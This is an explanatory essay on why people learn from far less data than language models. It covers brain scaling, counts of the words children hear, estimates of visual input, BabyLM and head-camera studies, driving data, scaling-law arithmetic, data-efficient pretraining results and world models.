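Estimates from fossil skulls give Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* 76 to 90 billion neurons, within the range of people today. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, but writing is only about 5,200 years old. Much of what sets people apart, including farming, mathematics and science, came long after the brain had reached its present size.

Accumulated knowledge may explain more of human intelligence than biology does. Werbos and Wack call culture an overlay on the brain. IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century with no biological change to account for it, though part of the rise may be familiarity with tests. Shulman would expect the same gain from doubling the brain's size. Werbos and Wack also cite Ildefonso, a deaf man who acquired his first language in his late twenties and only then became capable of abstract reasoning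 about relations. A chimpanzee named Ayumu beat untrained human adults at recalling a sequence of numerals, a memory test that depends little on culture.

People can also lose culture without any change to their brains. In his interview with Patel, Shulman mentions the Tasmanians, a small and isolated population that gave up some fishing techniques. In a small group only a few people know each skill, and if they die before teaching it, the group may lose skills faster than it invents new ones. Technology seems to have advanced faster in larger connected populations.

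Culture cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught them signs, but none came close to a child's command of language. People's ability to absorb what others know may come from their extra neurons or from something narrower, such as a stronger urge to copy, which Shulman also counts among the human differences. He treats culture as part of the scaling explanation, since it makes a large brain worth having. But the evidence that brain size produced the human lead weakens as culture explains more of it.

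A cultural explanation of human intelligence does not necessarily count against AI, because language models train on the written record of human culture and so start with much of what a child has to be taught. The comparison with apes does not help to show whether these models can add to that record as people do.

### What a scaling story would imply for AI

If Shulman is right, a larger brain and a longer education were enough to take a learning system from a chimpanzee's abilities to a person's, with no undiscovered ingredient, at least in systems that learn as brains do. But every animal in the comparison already had a learning system that had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Comparing species is therefore like comparing training runs of different sizes that all use the same method. It gives some idea of what size adds to that method, but doesn't show whether gradient descent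 on text is as good a method.

Yudkowsky interprets the same history differently. According to the AI researcher Rohin Shah's summary of the debate, he holds that general intelligence was absent in chimpanzees and appeared in humans with nothing in between. On this view, the abilities of smaller systems are a poor guide to what comes next. Shulman said that a huge kink in the loss curves for programming or mathematics would favour Yudkowsky's view if it came from a single discovery rather than from more inputs. The acceleration that METR found in OpenAI's loss record for 2026 would count only if one discovery caused it, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether one did.

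The small increase in scale from chimpanzees to humans is also a problem for the scaling account. A human brain is three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so if a human childhood is twice as long, a person gets about six times the training compute. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 70-fold. By the Chinchilla formula, a sixfold increase cuts the loss that training can remove by only about a quarter. So either culture and changes in the neurons account for much of the difference in intelligence, or brains gain far more from added scale than artificial networks do. In the second case, scale would have produced human intelligence, but brains would also have a better way of learning than artificial networks.

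## How much less data do people need?

If brains learn better than artificial networks, people should need less experience to reach the same skill. They clearly learn from far less language than developers use to train a chatbot, but estimates of the difference range from about a thousandfold to a millionfold, depending mostly on what is counted.

### Counting words

The best measurements come from children who wear small recorders all day while software counts the adult words spoken near them. In 329 families around Denver, the average was about 13,000 words in twelve hours. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports an average of about 17,000 words a day for 84 two-year-olds, with a range from 4,000 to 34,000. The two averages come to roughly 5 and 6 million words a year.

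*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a rough upper bound of a million words a month and a lower bound of 100,000, close to the extremes of that range. At the lower rate, a person has heard some 30 million words by the age of 20. At the higher rate, the total passes 200 million, and steady reading could raise it to 400 million. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on little text, uses a figure of 100 million words by age 13. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel estimates 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming 2,000 words an hour.

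For the models, a LessWrong essay written partly in reply to Byrnes lists some published totals. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Dividing Scout's 40 trillion by Patel's 200 million gives 200,000. Other choices give very different answers:

| Language a person has met | GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | Llama 4 Scout (40 trillion) | A model with 200 trillion |
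|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million words (age 20, lower bound) | 10,000 times | 1.3 million times | 6.7 million times |
| 100 million words (age 13) | 3,000 times | 400,000 times | 2 million times |
| 200 million words (adulthood) | 1,500 times | 200,000 times | 1 million times |
| 400 million words (age 20, upper bound) | 750 times | 100,000 times | 500,000 times |

The table counts each word as one token. English averages about four tokens for every three words, but the difference hardly matters here. The ratio varies by a factor of 13 depending on the person chosen and by a factor of more than 600 depending on the model. Patel's "close to a million fold" requires a training set of about 200 trillion tokens, which is in the upper part of his range for leading models.

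The ratio has grown since 2020 because developers use more text, but their models have also become far more capable, so the ratio doesn't measure data efficiency. Developers use some of the extra text to train small models for longer, which lowers running costs, and some to give models a breadth of knowledge that no person has. The average child may also hear more language than a child needs. Frank points out that children who hear much less can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

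A fairer comparison would measure how much data people and networks each need to acquire the same skill, such as learning a task from instructions. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the circuits a transformer needs for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. By Frank's bounds, a five-year-old has heard 6 to 60 million words, so the transformer needs roughly 40 to 800 times as much data. This range is probably too low, because a network with those circuits is still far from able to learn a board game. Frank also warns that psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while developers test models on complex reasoning, so even careful comparisons may not measure the same skill.

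For skills that a model learns after pretraining, the amount of data it needs relative to a person varies widely. Patel notes that a student works through a textbook problem once or twice, far fewer times than a model does in reinforcement learning. But a leading model can often pick up a new notation from a single example in its input.

### Adding what children see

Children learn from their senses as well as from words. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much data reaches a four-year-old through the optic nerves:

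2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A language model's training text of 10¹³ tokens, at 2 bytes per token, is 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, the child has received about 57 times as much data as the model.

The weakest number is the 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per second for each fibre. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed films of natural movement to guinea pig retinas and recorded from the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. They measured how much each cell's firing varied over a film, then subtracted the variation between repeats of the same film, which is noise. The remainder, which is information about the scene, averaged 6 to 13 bits per second depending on the type of cell. The guinea pig's 100,000 or so cells would together send about 875,000 bits per second, and the million cells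 of a human retina roughly ten million. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* gives a similar median of 7.5 bits per second per cell in awake mice.

The LessWrong reply to Byrnes reworks LeCun's estimate with 10 bits per fibre. It also extends the period to age 12, or about 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds, and counts the second eye as adding only 20%, because both eyes see much the same scene:

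10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

The estimate for the text uses 40 trillion tokens at about 4 bits per token. A computer stores a token in 16 bits, but much of a text is predictable, and only about 4 bits are information that a good reader could not have guessed. The text therefore holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the child has received about 15 times as much.

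That answer depends heavily on where in the visual system one counts. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an estimate for the light receptors of one eye, and *The restless brain* gives one for the layer where signals enter the visual cortex. Over the same twelve years, these estimates give totals that differ by a factor of 160,000:

| Point in the visual system | Bits per second | Total by age 12 (bits) | Compared with 40 trillion tokens |
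|---|---|---|---|
| Light receptors of one eye | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's rate | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 200 times as much |
| Optic nerves, Koch's rate | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 15 times as much |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10⁴ | 2 × 10¹² | One-eightieth as much |

Counting at the optic nerve is sensible, but it probably still gives too high a total. Koch's team treated every cell as independent, although neighbouring cells partly repeat one another. A child who looks at the same kitchen every morning also learns little from most of the signal. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, Scout's training text is still 400 times as large. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts a child's vision should also count the images that developers use to train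 their models.

### Growing up without sight or hearing

Both Patel and Byrnes object that people who lack most of this sensory data are no less intelligent. People blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. If the quantity of sensory data made people intelligent, blindness should impair people far more than it does.

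It is unclear how much sensory data a blind person loses. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. If so, a blind twelve-year-old has received at most about a seventh as much information as Scout's training text contains. The guess in the LessWrong reply is that the other senses together carry about as much as vision, in which case the blind child has still received much more information than the model. On either figure, people can lose half or more of their sensory data with little effect on general intelligence.

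This doesn't show that people could do without any sensory experience. Blind and deafblind people still handle objects, move around and deal with other people. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words that her teacher spelled into her hand, and later earned a university degree. Her case shows that such learning is possible, but group comparisons are harder because the conditions that cause deafblindness from birth often affect the brain as well.

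Patel extends the argument to language. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading, he says, take in far fewer than 200 million tokens and are still fully intelligent. He gives no measurements, and a deaf child whose parents sign may see a great deal of language. Having no language at all does seem to do harm. Ildefonso, a deaf man who could see well all his life, developed abstract reasoning only when he learned his first language. One man is weak evidence, but his case suggests that a few million words can matter more than a vast number of bits from the eye. That makes the word count a better guide to the gap than the sensory total, although neither measures skill.

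### Training language models on a child's share of words

The BabyLM competition tests what a network can learn from as much language as a child hears. Entrants train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and since 2025 the organisers have allowed only about ten passes over the text. The organisers supply a mixture of speech to children, conversation, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopaedia articles, which entrants may replace with their own text. The supplied mixture only loosely resembles what a child hears, and *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that 39% of the text in the first round was plausible input for a child.

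The most successful system so far is GPT-BERT, which won both text tracks in 2024. As The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains, it is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. The organisers retrained it under the stricter 2025 rules as a baseline. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 43.5 on an average of language tests and tests of human-like behaviour, while the best new system scored 39.0. With 10 million words, new systems beat it, the best scoring 42.3.

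A network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Charpentier and colleagues report that some BabyLM models, trained on roughly that much text, came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at telling a correct sentence from a slightly altered, incorrect one. The Llama model had trained on trillions of tokens, so most of its training text was unnecessary for this skill.

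The models learned other skills less well from so little data. They scored below 60% on a test of everyday knowledge where guessing gives 50%. They also did worse than both Llama and people on a set of language-understanding tasks, and much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. The organisers had hoped to test the models by giving them instructions in the input, but in-context learning was too unreliable, so they had to train each model separately on the harder tasks.

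Several ideas borrowed from childhood have also disappointed:

- Many teams ordered the text from easy to hard, as a school would, and few gained anything. One exception, in 2024, began by hiding nouns and verbs for the model to guess and moved on to other kinds of word later.
- No entry trained on pictures as well as text has beaten the organisers' own models. In 2025 the only one scored 26.7 on the vision tests, compared with 49.7 for the best baseline.
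- Feedback from a larger model, meant to resemble a parent's corrections, produced a best score of 37.6, below the leading models that had learned from text alone.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the fourth round would no longer have separate tracks for pictures and feedback, though entrants may still use either. The round adds a track in which a model must learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total.

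These failures are weak evidence that pictures or conversation don't help learning. A captioned photograph from the web is a poor substitute for a parent pointing at a dog, and the organisers supplied image data in a form that may have held entrants back. The models are also tiny. The GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words has about 120 million parameters, roughly a millionth of the number of synapses in the brain, so BabyLM does not test what a brain-sized network could learn from the same words.

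### Learning from a camera on a child's head

Head-mounted cameras record something closer to a child's experience. The best-known collection, SAYCam, contains video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. Their families recorded about two hours a week, producing 194 hours of video for one child, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025). By LeCun's count of waking hours, two hours a week is less than 3% of the time the child was awake.

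Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of one child's video, with no labels and no built-in knowledge of objects. On average, the best networks scored 70% as high on visual tests as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues used 61 hours of the video to train a network to match each frame with what people were saying at that moment. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's own surroundings, the network chose the right one 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With unfamiliar pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, it was right only 35% of the time.

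One child's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data, and found that networks could learn to match words with objects from each of the three children's recordings. This is good evidence that a general-purpose network can learn the meanings of common nouns from a small part of a toddler's experience. But a typical two-year-old says a few hundred words, including verbs, and combines them, which these networks do not attempt.

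More video helps, but nobody has recorded close to a whole childhood. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a newer collection called BabyView has 863 hours of video from 31 children, which is about 28 hours per child. Bria Long and colleagues, who made BabyView, found that networks improved with more hours of it but did worse than networks trained on curated collections, especially in vision. All 863 hours are about 5% of one child's waking time up to the age of four. Until someone records far more, it will be impossible to tell whether these networks lag behind children because they learn less from each hour or because they have had so few hours.

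### Learning to drive

Driving is the usual example outside language. A teenager who practises for 20 hours at an average of 30 miles per hour covers 600 miles. The LessWrong reply to Byrnes puts Waymo's total at about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's at 10 billion miles in customers' cars with a person supervising. Those totals are about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's 600 miles.

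A learner driver has sixteen years of experience and can already judge speed and distance, recognise cyclists and pedestrians, and expect a child to follow a ball into the road. Most learners have also spent years watching other people drive. Driving lessons teach the controls and the rules, and give practice at combining them. They resemble the short final stage of a language model's training, which follows a very long pretraining.

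Patel replies that even if all sixteen years count, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years contain roughly 90,000 waking hours. At 30 miles per hour, Tesla's mileage would take about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as long, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's would take 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as long as the sixteen waking years. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which could bring it closer to Patel's range.

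But mileage is a poor measure of how much data the systems needed. Waymo's total includes ordinary trips with passengers, and neither company has to train on every mile its cars drive. The systems must also meet a higher standard than a new driver with 20 hours of practice, who is one of the most dangerous drivers on the road. Both points narrow the gap, but nobody outside the companies can calculate by how much.

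Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of lessons with a company's whole data set is unfair. He proposes a better test, in which a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then get 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because if one could, someone would already have taken this much easier route. The LessWrong reply agrees that some ideas are missing, but suspects that a network able to pass the test would be too large for a car's computer. It gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of a known game-playing algorithm, with a few familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is far longer than a course of lessons but much shorter than a teenager's life, so if that guess is right,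 most of the data gap in driving would disappear.

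## What explains the difference in data?

People need perhaps a thousand to a million times less language than the leading models. There are at least five possible reasons, and all of them can be partly true. People bring knowledge to every new task, evolution prepared them to learn, their brains are very large, developers have had little reason to save data, and people can practise in their heads. Where researchers have measured one of these effects in language models, it is usually a factor of about ten or less, so how much of the difference the five explain together depends heavily on whether the factors multiply or overlap.

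### What people already know

A prior is what a learner expects before it sees any data from a task. If a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and each observation eliminates half of the remaining rules, it needs ten observations to find the right one. A learner that already knows the answer is one of four rules needs only two.

Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much such expectations help people in a simple platform game. Samuel Knoche describes the experiment in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), the LessWrong reply to Byrnes. In some versions of the game, the team drew keys, spikes and monsters as plain blocks. In others they added distracting blocks, hid the ladders and platforms behind a textured background, made objects with the same function look different, or turned the game on its side. Most of these changes slowed players substantially.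 When the team masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, players took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising the moves.

A reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for novelty played a smaller version of the game. Hiding the meaning of objects barely affected its performance, because it had no prior knowledge of objects, such as what a ladder is for.

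The tenfold slowdown probably understates how much priors help, because even in the hardest version players could still see shapes, steer a character and assume that objects persist when out of sight. A commenter on Knoche's essay pointed to an experiment that added priors instead of removing them. Researchers hand-coded general assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program, which then learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need. As another commenter objected, the program was not a deep network, but the result still suggests that much of people's speed at such games comes from what they know beforehand.

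Large networks also learn quickly when they have the right background. A language model can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, and it can adopt a project's coding conventions within a session. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the network's parameters. The attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones, change the network's internal activity until it encodes a solution to the new task. One theory is that these changes in activity amount to gradient descent, though researchers dispute it.

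Knoche concludes that the most extreme comparisons are unfair, because the person has prior experience and the network starts with none. That seems right for single tasks. But a model loses what it learned in context when the conversation ends, and harder skills still take a lot of data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel says developers need hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, even after pretraining, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language without nearly that many teachers.

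What people learn during their lives also can't explain why their lifetime totals are so much smaller than a model's. Teenagers need few driving lessons because they have watched things move for sixteen years, but the lifetime total already includes those years. If a childhood supplies less data than a pretraining run and still produces a more capable learner, the reason must be something present at birth or something about how the brain learns.

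### What evolution could have supplied

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals inherit solutions through what he calls a genomic bottleneck. As The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* explains, the genome directs the growth of circuits that can perform complex tasks with little experience. A spider, for example, can spin a web without first learning from examples. On this view, much of the training happened during 500 million years of evolution, and a newborn animal starts with the results.

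Patel objects that the genome is far too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a leading model. The genome is actually only about 750 megabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to store. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times the size of the genome.

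This rules out a genome that lists the strength of every synapse, but the genome could contain rules instead. A rule that connects every cell in a layer to its neighbours in the same pattern takes up very little space and can determine billions of connections. Zador's account has more difficulty explaining why people learn to read and program quickly. Spinning a web is a specific skill with a long evolutionary history, but reading and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically. If evolution explains why people learn them quickly, it must have supplied something more general.

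Some evidence suggests that a compact, general prior can help a language model. Knoche describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a network on cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to simple local rules. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the network could predict it only by inferring the rule from earlier parts of the sequence. After about 160 million tokens, the team switched to ordinary text, mathematics or code. The network then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would represent the same uncertainty, was up to 6% lower. Training first on the grids even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

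A few lines of code can generate these grids, so the genome would have room for something similar. But a factor of 1.5 is very small next to a thousand, and nobody knows how much better a prior found by evolution could be.

Adam Marblestone proposes that the genome's main contribution is a set of reward functions, built-in signals that lead us to seek some experiences and avoid others. Hunger and pain are examples, but curiosity and social approval may matter more for learning. This proposal fits the genome's limited space, because a reward function can have a short specification and still guide a lifetime of learning. Patel similarly thinks evolution found good settings and objectives for learning, while each person's experience does the equivalent of training the parameters.

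The best evidence for Marblestone's idea comes from Atari games in which points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge. A program that learns only from points hardly ever scores in these games, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Agent57, which also received rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set. Its success shows that curiosity makes some tasks learnable, but because it played for billions of frames, it is weak evidence that curiosity lets a program learn them from as little data as a person needs.

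It is also unclear how better rewards would help with language, where a network already gets a training signal from every token. Better rewards might lead a child to seek out the words and situations most worth learning from, whereas a model in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next. Nobody has measured how much data that would save. According to Knoche, Byrnes, who has written at length about reward functions, doubts that they explain much of the gap.

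### How much would more parameters save?

The brain's size could account for some of the gap. Patel's estimate that unlimited parameters would save about tenfold follows from the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in four steps:

1. Start with a compute-optimal network. At the best split, moving a little compute from text to parameters leaves the loss unchanged, which requires α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.
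2. The size penalty, A/N^α, is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + β/α)·B/D^β.
3. With unlimited parameters the size penalty disappears. The network can now reach the same loss with less text, D′, as long as B/D′^β = (1 + β/α)·B/D^β.
4. Rearranging gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is 1.82 to the power of 3.57, or about 8.5. With the constants corrected by Besiroglu's team, it is about 7. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports quite different exponents, fitted to newer data, that also give 8.5. At a factor of 7, a network of unlimited size could match Chinchilla's loss with 200 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. That is still a thousand times Patel's figure of 200 million for a person, which is why he makes his claim about a different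 scaling curve.

The answer depends on starting from a compute-optimal network. Small models trained on much more text than that have more to gain from size. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 55 with the original constants, or about 170 with the corrected ones. Part of the gap between people and today's small models therefore exists because developers chose to save money by training smaller models on more text.

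Knoche thinks this matters most in self-driving. The computer in a recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A brain with 150 trillion synapses, the figure Knoche uses, has nearly 5,000 times as many. If driving follows a similar scaling law, a network that must fit in a car needs far more miles of driving data than a larger one would. Size is a better explanation than the lack of a learned simulator, because Waymo and Tesla both already train in one.

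All of this extends the formula well beyond the single-pass training runs it is based on, none of which resembled a brain's combination of huge capacity and little language. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested the formula on networks with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and only 100 to 400 million different tokens. Because the formula adds the two penalties, it implies that having less text raises the loss of small and large networks by the same amount. In their experiments, the increase was greater for larger networks.

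This failure does not support the argument that brains need less data because they are larger. If scarce text hurts a large network more than a small one, the Chinchilla formula may overstate how much data extra parameters save. But these experiments covered a narrow range of ratios of parameters to data. The brain has about a million synapses for every word a child has heard by the age of 13, while the largest network Xu's team trained had at most 14 parameters for every unique token. Much of the brain does things other than language, but nobody has trained a network with a ratio near the brain's.

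### Getting more from the same text

Web text has been plentiful, so developers have usually found it cheaper to add new text than to learn more from the old. The simplest way to use less data is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) that up to four passes are almost as good as the same amount of new text, after which the gains shrink quickly.

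Eventually more passes do harm, because the network memorises its text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for this to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form the penalty is

P · R · N/U

where R is the number of extra passes, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the size of the network doubles the penalty, and so does halving the text. They then tested the formula's advice. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the fullest version of their formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while Muennighoff's recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes. The larger network had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller.

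Qin and colleagues also find that repetition helps large networks less. By their fitted formula, for a network of 600 million parameters with 20 tokens of text per parameter, repeating the text endlessly helps at most as much as having about five times as much text. For a network of Chinchilla's size, the limit is about 1.6 times. That figure is extrapolated from networks less than a hundredth as large, but it suggests that a brain-sized network could not make up for a lack of text with ordinary repetition.

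The word "ordinary" matters, because better training methods raise these limits. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, allowed themselves 200 million tokens of web text and as much computation as they liked. With the usual settings, networks began to overfit as the team added passes or parameters, and the best loss was 3.75. The team then increased weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so discourages memorising. The largest networks needed 30 times the usual amount. With weight decay, learning rate and passes tuned for each size, bigger networks were always better, and the loss followed

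L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The exponent is three times Chinchilla's, so the size penalty shrinks fast and soon has little left to give. At 1.4 billion parameters it is already below 0.04. A network of unlimited size would be worth 2.3 times as much text as the standard method, and the 1.4-billion-parameter network already achieved 2.1.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped more. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks achieved a lower loss than predicted for a single network of unlimited size, possibly because when any of several clues would give the right answer, each network learns to rely on a different one. The best result came from an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter networks, which matched the standard method trained on 3.75 times as much text. The often-quoted figure of 5.17 times is a projection for an unlimited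 number of networks, each of unlimited size.

NanoGPT Slowrun, an open competition, has taken this further. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, about as much as in BabyLM, and may use any amount of computation. The score is the amount of text that a standard method would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount used. The record has risen quickly:

- Gwern (2026), in *March 2026 News*, gave it as 5.5 times, and credited repeated passes, stronger regularisation, a change to the network's layers and ensembles.
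- On 19 March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) announced a score of 10 times, from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total.
- In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reached 12.9 times on loss and 16 times on the average of three question-answering tests.

Mandal's team raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles while training a 1.8-billion-parameter network. Each cycle moved the network to a somewhat different solution, and the team saved a copy at the end of each one, hundreds in total. They also trained later copies to match the predictions of the copy before. Finally, they set how much weight to give each copy, often giving more to copies that were individually mediocre but got different things right from the others.

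The record run required a lot of computation. It made 960 passes in total, or 96 billion tokens of training, to match what the standard method gets from about 1.3 billion new tokens. The combined system also takes more computation to use, since every copy has to process the input. Kim and colleagues showed that this extra computation during use is avoidable, because a single network trained on an ensemble's output kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

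A 13-fold gain in a competition only a few months old suggests that developers had not yet tried some easy ways to use less data. This gain overlaps with the gain from size, since the networks had hundreds of times more parameters than Chinchilla's ratio recommends for so little text, so multiplying 13 by the 7 or 8.5 from the formula would count the same effect twice. If the whole 13-fold gain applied to Llama 4 Scout, the model would still need about 3 trillion tokens, about 15,000 times a person's 200 million.

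The gain may not carry over to models of that size. Kim and colleagues predict from runs with up to 1.6 billion tokens that their gain will last as the amount of text grows, but Qin's results suggest that methods for getting more out of a text help larger networks less. Yang and colleagues (2025), whose work Knoche describes, got an encouraging result at a larger scale. They trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training collection, then added these documents to the collection. In runs of up to a trillion tokens, the added documents gave up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text gave.

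Gwern suspects that the usual way of training large networks is wrong for learning from little data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training a network of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, with very high learning rates that rise and fall in cycles. The high rates would stop the network from settling into a solution that only memorises its data. It would do badly for most of its training, then suddenly "catapult" to a solution that generalises as people do. In a related effect called grokking, small networks suddenly generalise long after they have memorised their training examples.

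The idea would explain why children learn slowly at first and remember so little verbatim. Gwern calls it speculative and, in the June 2026 version, rates it "unlikely" to be correct. No one has tested it at the size it calls for. Slowrun's winning method also uses cyclical learning rates on an oversized network, but its success provides little support for the idea. Mandal's team found that late copies from a long run were individually worse, so the benefit came from combining copies, and no single copy showed signs of a leap.

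### Practising in imagination

A world model is a learned simulator of the environment. A system with one can try actions in the simulator and learn from the results, as a chess player works through a line without touching the pieces. This could give the system much more practice than its real experience alone provides.

EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, learns to predict what each action will do. Before it moves, it samples several actions, simulates their consequences and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. It also returns to old games and works out better moves with its improved model. On the Atari 100k test, which allows about two hours of play per game, it beat the human baseline on 15 of 26 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, its median was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. The mean is higher because of a few enormous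 wins, as these scores reported by Knoche show:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

People beat every deep learning system in the comparison on nine of the games. These games mostly reward long plans, patience or systematic exploration of a maze, while the program wins at fast games that award points constantly. Knoche attributes the difference to the program's lack of prior knowledge. A person who starts Private Eye already knows what a detective does, while the program has to find out by accident. A commenter on the essay suggested another cause. People plan in large units, such as "go to the airport", while these programs plan one small action at a time.

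Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned a simulator of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised entirely inside the simulator. It was the first system to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. Obtaining them takes thousands of actions in sequence. Dreamer 4 did much better than earlier systems that had learned to imitate players from 100 times as much data. It learned most of what it could about the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' keystrokes.

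These are the best demonstrations that artificial networks can approach human data efficiency, but both were in closed worlds with fixed rules, and a person would need far less than 2,500 hours of Minecraft to find a diamond. The main training of language models has no real equivalent to these methods. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code uses real attempts, partly because running a program takes less computation and is more accurate than predicting its result with a model. A world model would help most where real attempts are slow or expensive, but nobody has built one broad enough to cover everything a language model does.

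Byrnes argues that imagined practice should count as data when comparing programs with people. AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, learned from 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider 40 million the important number. People aren't paying attention to the world around them while they replay a memory or plan a move, so imagining takes time away from new experience.

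The objection is weaker for sleep, when little new experience comes in, but nights are short. Replaying sixteen waking hours at normal speed would take two eight-hour nights. Going over each day four times, once awake and three times asleep, would therefore require replay at six times normal speed all night. Matching the 960 passes of the Slowrun record would require nearly 2,000 times normal speed. Sleeping animals do replay recent experience faster than it happened, so a few extra passes are plausible, but hundreds are very unlikely. When a commenter suggested that people might unconsciously run much faster simulations, Byrnes did not find it plausible and referred to arguments made elsewhere.

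### Familiar engineering or an undiscovered algorithm?

Knoche thinks these explanations account for most of the gap, and that a few known but unfinished pieces account for the rest, mainly world models, better rewards, replay, synthetic data and a way to keep learning after training. Knoche also doubts that the brain has a better basic learning rule than gradient descent. The rules neuroscientists have proposed have to work with slow, noisy cells that share little information, and on present evidence none matches backpropagation on computer hardware.

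Byrnes accepts that it is coherent to say that brains are like language models with 100 trillion parameters, and that their size explains both their ability and their data efficiency. Byrnes rejects this version of the story because brains differ from language models in too many other ways. Brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a world model, and do not learn by pure imitation as a language model does in pretraining. The wiring of the cortex also looks nothing like the layers of a transformer.

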